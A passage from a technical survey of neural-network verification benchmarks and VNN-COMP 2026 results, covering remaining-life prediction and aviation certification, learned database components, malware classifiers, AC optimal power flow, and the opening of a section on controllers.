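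Local proofs also leave gaps between the recorded windows. At α,β-CROWN's speed, a developer could check three properties around each of 10,000 recorded windows in a little over eight hours on one graphics card, if the tool didn't have to restart for each query. The result would be a statistic, such as "the property holds around 97% of recorded windows", with a proof for each window in that 97%. That is far better than spot checks, but a bearing that wears in a way the recordings do not contain could produce windows far from any of them, which the proofs would not cover.

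### ForMuLA: which requirements proof can support

Collins also studied the question with a regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In April 2023 they published a joint report, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). The verifiers in the competition are one kind of formal method. Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that the training process has produced a model fit for its purpose.

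ForMuLA compared these techniques with certification objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods can help to assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The project demonstrated this on a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment to support maintenance on the ground. The competition benchmark has the same application, and its networks are probably closely related to the project's.

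"Robustness" has a somewhat different meaning in certification than in the competition. Cofer (2023), in a presentation on the project for Collins, describes it as the response to inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is meant to handle. He compares it to the tests with abnormal inputs under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. The competition uses the word for the response to small changes around an ordinary recorded window, which is closer to what EASA calls stability. Proving robustness to all the smaller perturbations in the benchmark would thus give evidence about stability but little about behaviour at the edge of the operating conditions. The if-then properties come closest to compliance with intended behaviour, because they specify what the estimate should be.

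A verifier analyses the finished network and cannot determine whether the training recordings represent the bearings, routes and climates that the network will encounter in airline service. The ForMuLA demonstration covered data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour by combining formal methods with supporting statistical techniques. MLEAP, a two-year research project that EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, drew on ForMuLA's results. EASA lists the project's three subjects as the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation (performance on data that the model has not seen), and the robustness of the model and of the learning algorithm. Proofs about a trained network mainly address the last of these.

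Collins also describes the outcome more confidently than EASA does. According to Cofer's slides, the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives and benefited Collins's position as a technology leader. EASA says that the report recommends no particular methods or tools and aims to point out opportunities from a theoretical perspective. It also names scalability as the main unsolved problem, especially for models with many inputs. The competition results suggest that scalability is no longer a serious obstacle for local properties of networks of this size, but it probably remains one for properties that let hundreds of inputs vary widely.

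Another way around the problem is to build a predictor simple enough to verify. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) estimates the remaining life of jet engines from 13 numbers with 333 explicit rules. Its output is a piecewise polynomial, which solvers can represent without approximation, and the paper argues that properties such as monotonicity could be proven for it but not for an unconstrained network with a million parameters. No one has yet run a solver on the tree, so the advantage is theoretical. The competition's results also cast some doubt on whether parameter count determines what can be verified. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed very few pixels to change. The paper's argument is stronger for properties that must hold over the whole input space,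 where having 13 inputs instead of 400 is a real advantage.

### What aviation authorities ask for

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how to use formal proof to certify conventional aviation software. Europe's aviation rules for machine learning were still being developed in 2026.

EASA began by publishing guidance in a series of concept papers. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) report that this guidance and documents from aviation standards bodies recommend formal methods as a means of compliance at two stages, the management of the learning process and the verification of the inference model. The inference model is the version of the network that runs on the target equipment. It may use lower-precision numbers or a different software library, so the developer may have to repeat the proofs for it. A means of compliance is a way to show that a product meets an objective, and applicants can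 usually propose a different one, so formal proof is accepted but not required.

In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the requirements of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The proposal covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with a person (Level 2). Unmanned Airspace reports that the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow later. A network that advises a maintenance planner looks like a Level 1 system trained by supervised learning.

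The first proposal is generic, however. Bailey (2025) writes in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second, planned for 2026, would apply it to the regulations of the individual aviation domains. A maintenance organisation would know exactly which objectives it had to meet only after that second proposal. Bailey also reports that the first proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which could include maintenance advice on the ground.

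The work on formal methods should remain relevant to these rules. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rules on Issue 02 of the concept paper, and ForMuLA examined objectives from the same issue. EASA has since published a proposed Issue 03 and invited comments on it until 12 August 2026.

In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration learns from the applications companies bring to it and settles questions case by case, in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 roadmap focuses on the evidence needed for specific uses and leaves broader standards for later. An American company with a maintenance predictor could therefore propose verification results as part of its evidence, but there would be no general rule for how much weight they carry.

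The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aeronautical products (SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324). In November 2026, the paper on the fuzzy tree still described the assurance of health-monitoring analytics as "being written".

Airlines can already make limited use of such predictors. They plan scheduled maintenance with a method called MSG-3, and an analysis within it can result in "maintenance credit", which allows monitoring to replace some scheduled work. The operator's authority validates the ground-based algorithm for effectiveness and reliability, and the credit is limited to tasks that do not concern safety. A proof that sensor errors cannot change an estimate by more than a few hours would support the claim of reliability. Effectiveness depends on how closely the estimates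 match the lives of real parts, which an operator can establish only from service records.

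## Networks inside computer systems: database indexes, query estimates, video streaming and malware detection

Software engineers have begun to replace hand-written parts of databases, operating systems and networked services with neural networks. A network can pick up patterns in the data that a fixed rule would miss. But it may return an arbitrary number for some input, and the software around it may depend on the answer being roughly right. The NN4Sys benchmark (short for "neural networks for computer systems") contains 11 such networks, of which two act as database indexes, four estimate the size of query results and five choose video quality. The α,β-CROWN team proposed it with Shuyi Lin and Cheng Tan of Northeastern University. A separate benchmark, MalBeWare, tests malware classifiers.

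### Three predictions and their properties

A database keeps its records sorted by a key, such as an order number, and uses an index to find the position of a given key. The usual index is a tree that the database follows from the root down. A learned index is a network that predicts the position from the key. The prediction is rarely exact, so the database searches a window around it. A window of 100 positions on either side always contains the record if the network is never wrong by more than 100. If the network is wrong by 350 for some key, the database misses the record and reports that it doesn't exist.

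The property to verify for a learned index is a bound on the error in its predicted positions. Each specification pairs intervals of keys with intervals of positions. For example, if positions 1,000 to 1,010 hold the keys from 5,000 to 5,200 and the permitted error is 100, the network must map every key in that range to a position between 900 and 1,110.

A developer can find the network's largest error on existing records without a proof, by running it on every stored key. The proof is needed only for the keys in between, which matter when, for example, a user asks for all orders from number 5,003 upwards and no order has that number.

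Cardinality estimation predicts how many rows a query will return, and the database uses this number to choose how to run the query. If the estimate is ten rows, it can look each one up individually, but if the estimate is a million, reading the whole table is faster. A bad estimate doesn't change the answer, but the query may take minutes instead of milliseconds.

In adaptive bitrate selection, a streaming video player downloads a video in short segments and picks a quality for each one, based on information such as recent download speeds. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stops to wait for data, and if it is too low, the picture is needlessly blurred.

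For both uses, NN4Sys has error bounds like those for the index, and monotonicity properties. A query for orders under 200 euros must return at least as many rows as a query for orders under 100 euros, so its estimate should not be lower. Likewise, a better connection should not lead to worse video.

### Monotonicity as a query on one network

Checking monotonicity requires comparing two inputs, which the property language of 2022 could not express directly. Collins Aerospace got around this by comparing each estimate with a fixed number, whereas the NN4Sys proposers changed the network. Their notes on that year's version, *VNNComp22 NN4Sys*, describe a "dual" model with two identical copies of the estimator. A split operator sends the first half of a double-length input to one copy and the second half to the other, and the model outputs the difference between the two estimates.

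Let N be the estimator, x₁ the price limit in the narrower query and x₂ the limit in the wider one. The dual model computes

D(x₁, x₂) = N(x₁) − N(x₂).

If x₁ is never larger than x₂, monotonicity requires D to be at most 0 everywhere. A counterexample is a pair of queries for which D is positive. Searching for one is an ordinary verification problem about one network with one output, so any verifier that supports the split operator can attempt it.

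The specification still has to ensure that the two queries are in the right order. Version 1 of the VNN-LIB language could not express linear relations between inputs, such as x₁ ≤ x₂, so the order has to follow from the separate limits on each input. For example, if x₁ varies from 5 to 10 and x₂ from 10 to 15, every pair is in order.

These ranges touch at 10, which causes a problem. When both limits are 10, the two copies receive the same input and D is exactly 0, so even slightly loose bounds leave the query undecided. Suppose that linear relaxation gives N(x₁) ≤ 2x₁ + 1 and N(x₂) ≥ 2x₂ − 1. Subtracting the second from the first gives

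D ≤ 2(x₁ − x₂) + 2.

The worst case is x₁ = x₂ = 10, where the bound is 2. If x₂ starts at 11 instead, the worst case is 2 × (10 − 11) + 2 = 0, and the property follows without any splits. With this gap, however, the proof no longer covers pairs of limits less than one unit apart. A small tolerance on D would have a similar effect, since it would permit small violations.

Version 2 of VNN-LIB can describe both runs and their order, so new benchmarks no longer need a dual model for this purpose. NN4Sys provides its specifications in versions 1 and 2 of the format.

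### What the proposers changed to fit the verifiers

The learned index, originally a tree of small networks, needed a larger change. The first network's rough prediction determines which of several second-stage networks handles the key. Switching between networks this way was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle, so the proposers trained a single larger network to do the whole job.

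The benchmark's index comes in two sizes, with three or five hidden layers of 128 neurons. The smaller has about 33,000 parameters, the fewest of any network in the benchmark. Training a single network to follow the contents of a database accurately proved difficult, so the developers alternated between training and verification. They were therefore training the network to satisfy the index properties, so it isn't surprising that the properties hold.

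The proofs apply to a substitute rather than to the tree an engineer would want to use. Verifying the tree itself may be possible, because the switch only selects among a limited number of networks. For example, a verifier could first prove that keys from 5,000 to 5,200 always go to the seventh or eighth network, and then check those two on that range. This would take many queries, but each would be an ordinary one involving only a small network.

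Lin, He and colleagues (2024) address this mismatch in *NN4SysBench*. They argue that verifiers overlook or barely support some characteristics of networks in computer systems, and they built their collection from real applications to demonstrate this. They also made a version that existing tools can process, which they describe as about equally difficult. The competition uses these adapted networks, so its results cannot show how verifiers would handle the original designs.

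The project tested two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. On the smaller index network, α,β-CROWN proved three sets of ten properties in 3.1, 6.7 and 72.5 seconds. Marabou needed only 0.6 seconds for the first set. A verifier that is slower in general can thus be faster on a small network with one input, where α,β-CROWN gains little from its graphics card. In the 2026 competition, Vibecheck took 55 seconds in total to prove all 24 instances that appear to concern the index, though these are not necessarily the same as the project's.

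According to the slides for *NN4SysBench*, earlier versions had appeared in the competition for three consecutive years. The 2022 version covered only indexes and cardinality estimation, and the five bitrate networks were added later. Solved rates for the whole benchmark therefore cannot be compared between 2022 and 2026.

### The 2026 results by use

The 2026 benchmark has 194 instances, on networks with 33,000 to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved the property in every instance. Ladner and colleagues list the run times without naming the use behind each instance, but the instances can be grouped by use fairly safely from the numbers.

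Instances 105 to 128 very probably belong to the learned index. These 24 instances are the only ones that nnenum, a tool for ReLU networks, could solve. Their number fits two networks that share the same 12 specifications, as does the fact that the whole benchmark has exactly 12 fewer specifications than instances. The last 65 instances form four series of run times that start low and then climb, which fits the four cardinality networks. The first 105 would then be the bitrate instances.

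| Tool | Bitrate (105) | Index (24) | Cardinality (65) | All (194) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 105 | 24 | 65 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 105 | 24 | 55 | 184 |
| PyRAT | 105 | 24 | 34 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 22 | 64 | 121 |
| N2v | 35 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| NNV | 7 | 24 | 0 | 31 |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| nnenum | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

CORA also entered this benchmark but solved nothing. Agate's only answer was wrong.

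In this grouping, all of Vibecheck's and PyRAT's failures are in cardinality estimation, partly because the networks are large. The proposers' 2022 notes give hidden sizes of 128 and 2,048 neurons. Fully connecting two layers takes about 16,000 weights at the smaller size and 4.2 million at the larger. The dual models also contain two copies of each network.

The other likely reason is how the proposers packaged the properties. They note that one specification file may contain several instances, and judging by the run times, later files seem to hold more. In the last series, α,β-CROWN's time rises from 3.9 seconds to 75, and NeuralSAT's from 8.4 to 148. Vibecheck's times climb steadily to 291 seconds on instance 186, and it solves none of the seven after that. The time limit for these instances was probably about 300 seconds, although the six-hour total allows an average of only 111 seconds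 per instance.

The smooth increase, unlike the uneven run times typical of branching, suggests that the tools were doing a growing amount of routine work. An engineer could divide such a file into separate queries and run them on several machines, so most of Vibecheck's timeouts are probably a smaller obstacle than the solved rate implies. PyRAT's timeouts are harder to interpret, because it proved the first instance of the last series in 7.6 seconds and the second in 134, then solved none of the remaining 21.

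Seventy of NeuralSAT's 73 unsolved instances are consecutive ones in the bitrate group, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT typically proved these in 1.5 to 6 seconds. NeuralSAT most likely couldn't process this type of network or property at all. Its developers list the same version of their code for 2026 as they did in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues. A slow proof would give an engineer the same empty result, but a longer time limit might help there, whereas an unsupported operation requires a different tool or a change to the network.

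No tool refuted any of the 194 properties, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the tools can find faults in networks of this kind. A defective verifier that always returned "proven" would get full marks.

### When a proof is worth more than a runtime check

A systems engineer can often check the network's answer while the program runs, which takes less work than verifying the network beforehand. A database can compare the key it wants with the keys at the edges of the search window, and widen the search if the key lies outside. A wrong prediction then slows the search, but the database still finds the record. A proven error bound would let the engineer leave out this fallback, but the database could miss records if the proof doesn't match the current data.

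That risk arises when a database changes. If someone inserts 500 records near the beginning, every later record moves by 500 positions, and a proof that the error is below 100 no longer applies to the table. The developer would have to update or retrain the network, generate new specifications and run the verifier again. Verifying the index instances takes seconds, so this is feasible after a nightly rebuild but not after every insertion.

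Runtime checks also work for the simpler bitrate properties. A video player can override the network if it selects the highest quality when the buffer is nearly empty. Proving in advance that the network never does this is useful mainly because the player then doesn't need the check, and a failure would only annoy a viewer.

Proof is most useful for monotonicity in cardinality estimation. The database handles one query at a time and usually has no second estimate to compare, so it cannot easily detect a violation, and tests can't cover all pairs of queries. The proofs of all 65 instances are therefore encouraging, although the specifications cover only selected ranges, not every query a user might write.

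As with the equipment-life predictor, a network that always gives the same estimate would satisfy monotonicity. The error bounds would rule this out if they covered enough queries, but writing them requires knowing the true row counts. The database can supply these counts for simple range filters. If 3,000 orders are under 100 euros and 5,000 are under 200, a filter with any limit in between must return 3,000 to 5,000 rows. Queries that combine several tables are harder to bound this way, and they are often where a good estimate matters most.

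### Malware classifiers

The malware detection benchmark MalBeWare has 150 instances, which apply 50 specifications to each of three classifiers. The classifiers have between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs. That number of inputs would fit an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and researchers often turn the bytes of a program into a greyscale image to detect malware. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the properties, which are most likely local robustness around individual files.

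α,β-CROWN solved all 150 instances, proving 121 properties and refuting 29. SuperSimple, the baseline that never branches, solved 149, as did NeuralSAT and Bright, a new verifier from the University of Kent. Vibecheck solved 148. It proved all 121 true properties but missed two of the counterexamples.

SuperSimple settled every property except instance 146, which only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved, in 35.1 and 42.7 seconds. For most of the other proofs near the end of the list, α,β-CROWN took about 0.4 seconds, while SuperSimple took about 21 seconds on a machine without a graphics card. The time limit averages about 100 seconds per instance, so SuperSimple still finished these proofs well within the limit.

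The benchmark is easy for most of the leading tools, but some others had trouble. CORA solved 126 instances, N2v solved 60, and nnenum solved 87 with two wrong answers. A developer's choice of tool therefore still matters, even though good bounds are almost enough to get the best result.

The solved rate is also a poor measure of how well the classifiers resist attack. The 29 refutations mean that 19% of the properties are false. If these are robustness properties, a small change to the input alters the classification in those cases. A developer should look at these counterexamples first, but a changed input may not correspond to any working program. Altering arbitrary bytes usually breaks an executable, and a verifier may also choose fractional values that no byte can have.

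The 121 proofs have the opposite weakness, because malware authors are not restricted to small changes. They can compress or encrypt a program, add unused code, or recompile it with different settings. If the classifier sees the file as an image, a single extra byte near the beginning shifts all the later bytes and may change many pixels by a large amount. A proof for small changes to each pixel would not cover this.

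Verification suits malware detection because attackers look for the rare inputs that ordinary tests miss. To benefit from it, a security team would have to describe the changes an attacker can make without breaking the program. Padding at the end of a file is a promising place to start. The program normally ignores these bytes, so the specification could let them take any value and keep the rest of the file fixed. This would allow a much wider range of inputs than small changes to each pixel do, so the quick proofs on the current benchmark give little indication of how long such a query would take.

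## Electric power: learned solutions to optimal power flow

Grid operators have to decide, often many times a day, how much electricity each power plant should produce. AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF) calculates the cheapest settings that meet demand without overloading equipment. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed a benchmark, ml4acopf, in which a neural network predicts these settings and the verifier checks how badly the prediction can break the grid's constraints. The network returns many numbers that must be physically consistent with each other, whereas a predictor of remaining life returns only one.

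### Why an operator might replace the solver

In a power grid, generators, consumers and lines meet at points called buses, such as substations. The calculation takes the demand at each bus and returns the production of each generator and the voltage at each bus. In an alternating-current grid, demand and production both consist of active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth as the voltage alternates. Operators have to plan reactive power too, because it uses line capacity and affects the voltage.

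The equations that link voltages to power are nonlinear, so a conventional solver searches step by step and may settle on settings that aren't the cheapest. Operators also want answers for many possible levels of demand, wind and sunshine. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with a solver on grids of 57 to 793 buses. Networks that predict only the generator settings, with a simpler calculation for the rest, were 40 to 140 times as fast as the solver. Networks that predict the voltage at every bus were about 6,800 to 60,000 times as fast. The cost of the predicted settings was within about 4% of the solver's.

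A network returns settings for any demand, whether or not they satisfy the constraints, whereas a solver that finishes successfully returns settings that satisfy them to within a small tolerance.

### The four constraints

The benchmark checks four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: at each bus, production minus consumption must equal the sum of the flows into the connected lines.
- Thermal limits: the flow on each line must stay within its limits, because an overloaded line overheats.
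- Generation bounds: each generator's active and reactive power must stay within its limits.
- Voltage bounds: the voltage at each bus must stay within its limits.

The generation and voltage bounds are simple comparisons if the network predicts these quantities directly. The line flows take more work. For a line between buses 1 and 2, the active power that enters at bus 1 is

p₁₂ = g·v₁² − g·v₁·v₂·cos θ + b·v₁·v₂·sin θ.

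Here v₁ and v₂ are the voltages at the two ends, and θ is the angle by which the alternating voltage at bus 1 leads the voltage at bus 2. The constants g and b describe the line. A similar equation gives the reactive power. The power-balance constraint adds these flows over all the lines at a bus, so it contains more squares, products, sines and cosines.

Small errors in the angles can cause large errors in the flow. Suppose g = 1, b = 10 and both voltages are 1, in the relative units that power engineers use. Raising θ from 0.10 to 0.12 radians, just over one degree, raises the flow from about 1.00 to about 1.20. A prediction that looks accurate at every bus can therefore overload a line or leave a bus badly out of balance.

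### A network that computes its own violation

The benchmark's network has two parts. The first, the predictor, uses only matrix multiplications and ReLU neurons to turn the demand into a proposed plan. The second evaluates the physical equations for this plan and outputs the size of the violation. The proposers joined the two because the first version of VNN-LIB could not express trigonometric functions. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the report on the benchmark's first year, already gives this explanation.

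With this construction, the query file only needs a range for each demand and a threshold. For example, it might let each demand vary by 1% and define a counterexample as any combination of demands that gives an imbalance above 0.05 at a bus. NN4Sys uses the same method in its dual model, which computes the difference between two estimates inside the network.

The threshold is needed because a trained network almost never satisfies an equation such as power balance exactly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the goal is to verify that the worst violation stays within an acceptable tolerance. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations, so the proposers may now be able to move some of the equations into the query file, but the verifier would still have to bound the same functions.

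### Why sines and products are harder than ReLUs

Once a verifier splits a ReLU at 0, each case is linear and adds no further error to the bounds. A sine, however, stays curved no matter how often the verifier splits it, so a straight-line approximation always leaves some gap. Between 0 and 1, the straight line joining the ends of the sine curve runs up to 0.06 below it. Splitting at 0.5 reduces the largest gap to about 0.02, and each further halving cuts it to roughly a quarter.

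To prove that a violation stays below a threshold, the verifier has to keep splitting the problem until the gaps left in its bounds are smaller than the margin between the worst violation and the threshold. If that margin is very small, the verifier may need an enormous number of splits. If it is zero, no finite number is certain to be enough.

Products have a similar problem. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and a network multiplies it by y = 1 − x. The largest possible result is 0.25, at x = 0.5. Separate ranges for x and y give an upper limit of 1, and the usual linear relaxation, which uses the fact that the product can exceed neither x nor y, gives 0.5. Now split the range of x at 0.5. In the lower half, x is at most 0.5 and y is at least 0.5, so (0.5 − x)(y − 0.5) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

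xy ≤ 0.5x + 0.5y − 0.25.

Since x + y = 1, the right-hand side is exactly 0.25. The upper half gives the same limit, so one split is enough here. In a grid, the verifier has to do this for products of voltages that depend on hundreds of demands through several layers of ReLUs.

### Branch and bound for general functions

For some years, branch and bound worked mainly on ReLU networks. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to other nonlinear functions with a method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

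The verifier must first choose where to split. For a ReLU the only sensible point is 0, but for a sine the best point depends on the range, and the middle may be a poor choice. Before verification, GenBaB searches each possible range for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of the split, and stores the results in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest entry. Building the table took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes for the networks that Shi and colleagues timed, and one table serves every query on the same network.

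The verifier also has to choose which of thousands of candidate values to split. Computing the new bound for each one would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it using linear bounds saved from the initial pass. These bounds relate each candidate directly to the input, so GenBaB can skip the layers in between.

A value can also be an input to several functions. For example, the voltage at a bus appears in the equation for every line that meets there. GenBaB splits the voltage itself rather than one particular product, so a single split can tighten the bounds for all of these lines.

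Branching with GenBaB has a large benefit for strongly curved functions. On one small image classifier with sine activations, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 instances without branching and 60 with GenBaB.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Shi and colleagues also ran the 2023 version of the power benchmark, which had 23 instances, and describe their work as the first to support it. A simple attack found a counterexample to one instance. For the other 22, the number of proofs depended on what the verifier could split:

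| Method | Proven, of 22 |
|---|---|
| No branching | 16 |
| Splits on ReLUs only, older rule for choosing neurons | 18 |
| Splits on ReLUs only, GenBaB's rule | 21 |
| Splits on all functions | 22 |

The verifier solved only one more instance by splitting the sines and products, but three more with the better choice of ReLU neurons to split. With so few instances the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the ReLU predictor was at least as much of an obstacle as the physics. The verifier still needed the linear bounds on sines and products to process the second part of the network at all.

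*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues repeat the earlier description of the construction. The 2026 edition has 69 instances, three times the original 23, so the proposers may have kept the old queries and added variants of the networks. The organisers label this version 2024, so tool developers have probably known it for about two years. According to the statistics of Ladner and colleagues, the time limits total 11.5 hours, well above the nominal six, and average 600 seconds per instance, about five times as long as for ACAS Xu.

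| Tool | Proven | Refuted | Solved, of 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 68 (98.6%) |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 66 (95.7%) |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 48 (69.6%) |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 40 (58.0%) |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 19 (27.5%) |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 17 (24.6%) |
| N2v | 13 | 3 | 16 (23.2%) |
| SobolBox | 0 | 3 | 3 (4.3%) |

Agate gave 15 answers, all wrong, and the other four tools have no results on this benchmark.

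Seven tools can now prove at least some of these properties, but their results differ much more than on ReLU problems. NeuralSAT solved 98% of the ACAS Xu instances but 70% here, PyRAT fell from 100% to 58%, and NNV fell from 95% to 28%. An engineer whose network contains sines and products therefore has fewer tools to choose from, and would have trouble confirming a result with a second tool because only Vibecheck comes close to α,β-CROWN.

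SuperSimple proved 17 of the true properties, about a quarter, using only simple bounds. The rest needed branching or better bounds, so this benchmark is harder for the verifiers than the maintenance or malware problems. But α,β-CROWN's result probably makes it look somewhat better than it is, because its developers used an earlier version of this benchmark to demonstrate GenBaB.

### What the 62 proofs cover

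Each query starts from a pattern of demand that has a valid AC-OPF solution and lets the demand vary around it. The proposers acknowledge that the variation "does not exactly match physical laws". Real demands tend to move together, since a cold evening raises consumption across a whole region. Active and reactive demand are also linked, because each appliance draws them in a fairly fixed proportion. If a query lets every demand value vary independently, it includes combinations that would never occur.

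For a proof this is harmless, since a guarantee for too many patterns also covers the realistic ones. A refutation is harder to interpret, because the altered pattern may have no solution that meets the demand within the limits, even though the starting pattern has one. Before blaming the network for one of the six counterexamples, an engineer should run a conventional solver on the same demand. If the solver finds a valid plan, the network is at fault.

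The proposers also chose the size of the changes and the violation thresholds by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample, as several other benchmarks do. This makes the problems interesting for verifiers but weakens the proofs as evidence about the grid. If a network's worst violation is large, the threshold has to be large too, and a proof then guarantees only that the violation stays below that threshold. An operator would instead set the threshold at the overload a line can tolerate, and the same tools might then refute far more than six properties.

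The six refutations show that the verifiers can find counterexamples that the proposers' attack evidently missed. PyRAT found as many as α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, although it proved far fewer properties. A developer who only wants to find faulty predictions could therefore use any of the three.

The proposers' description does not give the size of the grids. The largest grid that Giraud and colleagues studied has 793 buses, whereas models of large real transmission grids have thousands or tens of thousands. A bigger grid has more demands that can vary and more lines whose flows the verifier has to bound. Not every query gets harder in proportion, though, because a query about one line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, and the verifier can ignore the neural network's other outputs.

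Line outages increase the number of proofs needed, because the second part of the network contains the constants of every line and a proof holds for only one configuration of the grid. Operators normally plan for the loss of any single line, and each loss changes the equations. For a grid with 500 lines, checking the four kinds of constraint once for each outage would take 2,000 queries. At 600 seconds each, they would take one machine about two weeks for a single pattern of demand. Several machines could run the queries in parallel, but the predictor would also have to work for each altered grid.

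### Guarantees for the whole range of demand

A verifier cannot practically cover all the demands a grid may see by combining local proofs. The 118-bus test grid has 99 loads, each with active and reactive demand, so the neural network has 198 inputs, too many for a verifier to split the range of each one. Power engineering researchers have therefore tried to bound the worst violation directly over the whole range of demands.

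*Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) did this for networks that predict power flow, which means finding the state of the grid without minimising cost. It relaxes the ReLUs' on-off choices and the quadratic power equations together, and its bounds can be much tighter than those of the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

Giraud and colleagues let every load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value and ran α,β-CROWN on the full range. A verifier checks only whether a violation can exceed a given number, so they ran it repeatedly in a binary search. For instance, if it proved that the violation stays below 8, they tried 4 next, and if that failed, they tried 6. They limited the whole search to 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 for the larger ones. The lowest upper limit proven when time runs out is still valid.

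They also trained a second set of networks with a penalty for the worst violation that fast bound propagation could not rule out. Each number in the table is the largest violation of a generator's active-power limit for a network that predicts all voltages, in units that are customarily 100 MW.

| Grid | Ordinary training: found in tests | Ordinary training: guaranteed limit | Training with bounds: found in tests | Training with bounds: guaranteed limit |
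|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The guarantee for the ordinary 793-bus network is useless because it only limits violations to 3,820 units, or 382,000 MW, about 29 times the grid's entire nominal demand. Training with bounds lowers this limit to 466 MW, mainly by making the network easier to bound, since the largest violation in 5,000 test cases hardly changes. An engineer who intends to verify a network should plan for verification during training, although training with bounds took 42% longer on the largest grid.

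Even the better guarantees are mostly too weak to use. Giraud and colleagues write that they verified all operational constraints, meaning that they proved an upper bound on each kind of violation. Among the networks that predict all voltages, only the line limits on the 57-bus grid are proven to hold without any violation. On the 793-bus grid, the voltage could exceed its limits by up to 0.35 of the nominal value, whereas transmission voltages normally stay within about a tenth of nominal. The true worst case may be much smaller, since the tests found violations of only 0.05, but this has not been proven.

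These networks predict voltages as pairs of coordinates instead of a magnitude and an angle, so a verifier has to handle only products and squares, not sines and cosines. This doesn't make the predictions more reliable, because a line with very low resistance to current turns a tiny voltage error into a large power error. In one example from Giraud and colleagues, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50.

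Networks that predict only generator settings have smaller errors, and their solutions always balance, because a conventional power-flow calculation fills in the rest. But this calculation is iterative, and bound propagation cannot pass through it, so a verifier can check the generators' own limits but not the line flows or the voltages elsewhere. Networks that predict the full solution are faster and can be verified completely, but there is more to verify.

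### When an operator needs the proof

As with a database index, a check while the program runs can often replace a proof. The second part of the benchmark's network computes the violation for a given plan in a single pass. If the violation is too large, the operator can use the conventional solver instead. The operator can also give the prediction to the solver as a starting point, so that a bad prediction only makes the solver take longer. Giraud and colleagues point out that generator settings outside their limits are easy to correct by setting them to the nearest permitted value. Voltages and line flows need stronger guarantees because operators cannot set them directly.

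A proof is more valuable when there is no time for the fallback, as in automatic control that must act within a fraction of a second. Planners could also use a proof to know in advance that the network will not need the solver for a certain range of demand, so that they can rely on its speed. The local proofs in the competition are strong enough for this only if their tolerance and range match what the grid needs. For the full range of demand, Giraud and colleagues' guarantees are too loose even on the 57-bus grid. The line limits hold there, but the voltage could still exceed its limits by 0.13 of the nominal value.

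## Controllers: stability certificates, aircraft taxiing and adaptive cruise control

A controller repeatedly reads a machine's state and chooses an action, such as the thrust of a drone's rotors or the acceleration of a car. Each action changes the state and therefore the next action. The verifiers in VNN-COMP analyse one pass through a network, so they cannot analyse this loop directly. The ACAS Xu proofs had the same limitation.

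Control engineers have long used certificates to guarantee that a machine behaves well for as long as it runs. A certificate is a function that expresses a condition on a single step, and the guarantee follows if the condition holds in every relevant state. Two benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve, consist of certificates to check. LinearizeNN concerns the output of a controller, as does the adaptive cruise control benchmark, judging by its name. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers the control loop itself over time.

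The table gives the number of properties each tool proved and refuted on the four benchmarks, from the results of Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool has no correct answers on that benchmark. ACT is a verifier from the University of New South Wales.

| Tool | LSNC-ReLU (80) | cersyve (12) | LinearizeNN (60) | Adaptive cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 + 12 | 6 + 6 | 59 + 1 | 34 + 16 |
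| Vibecheck | 68 + 12 | 6 + 6 | 59 + 1 | 32 + 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 + 8 | 5 + 6 | 59 + 1 | 32 + 17 |
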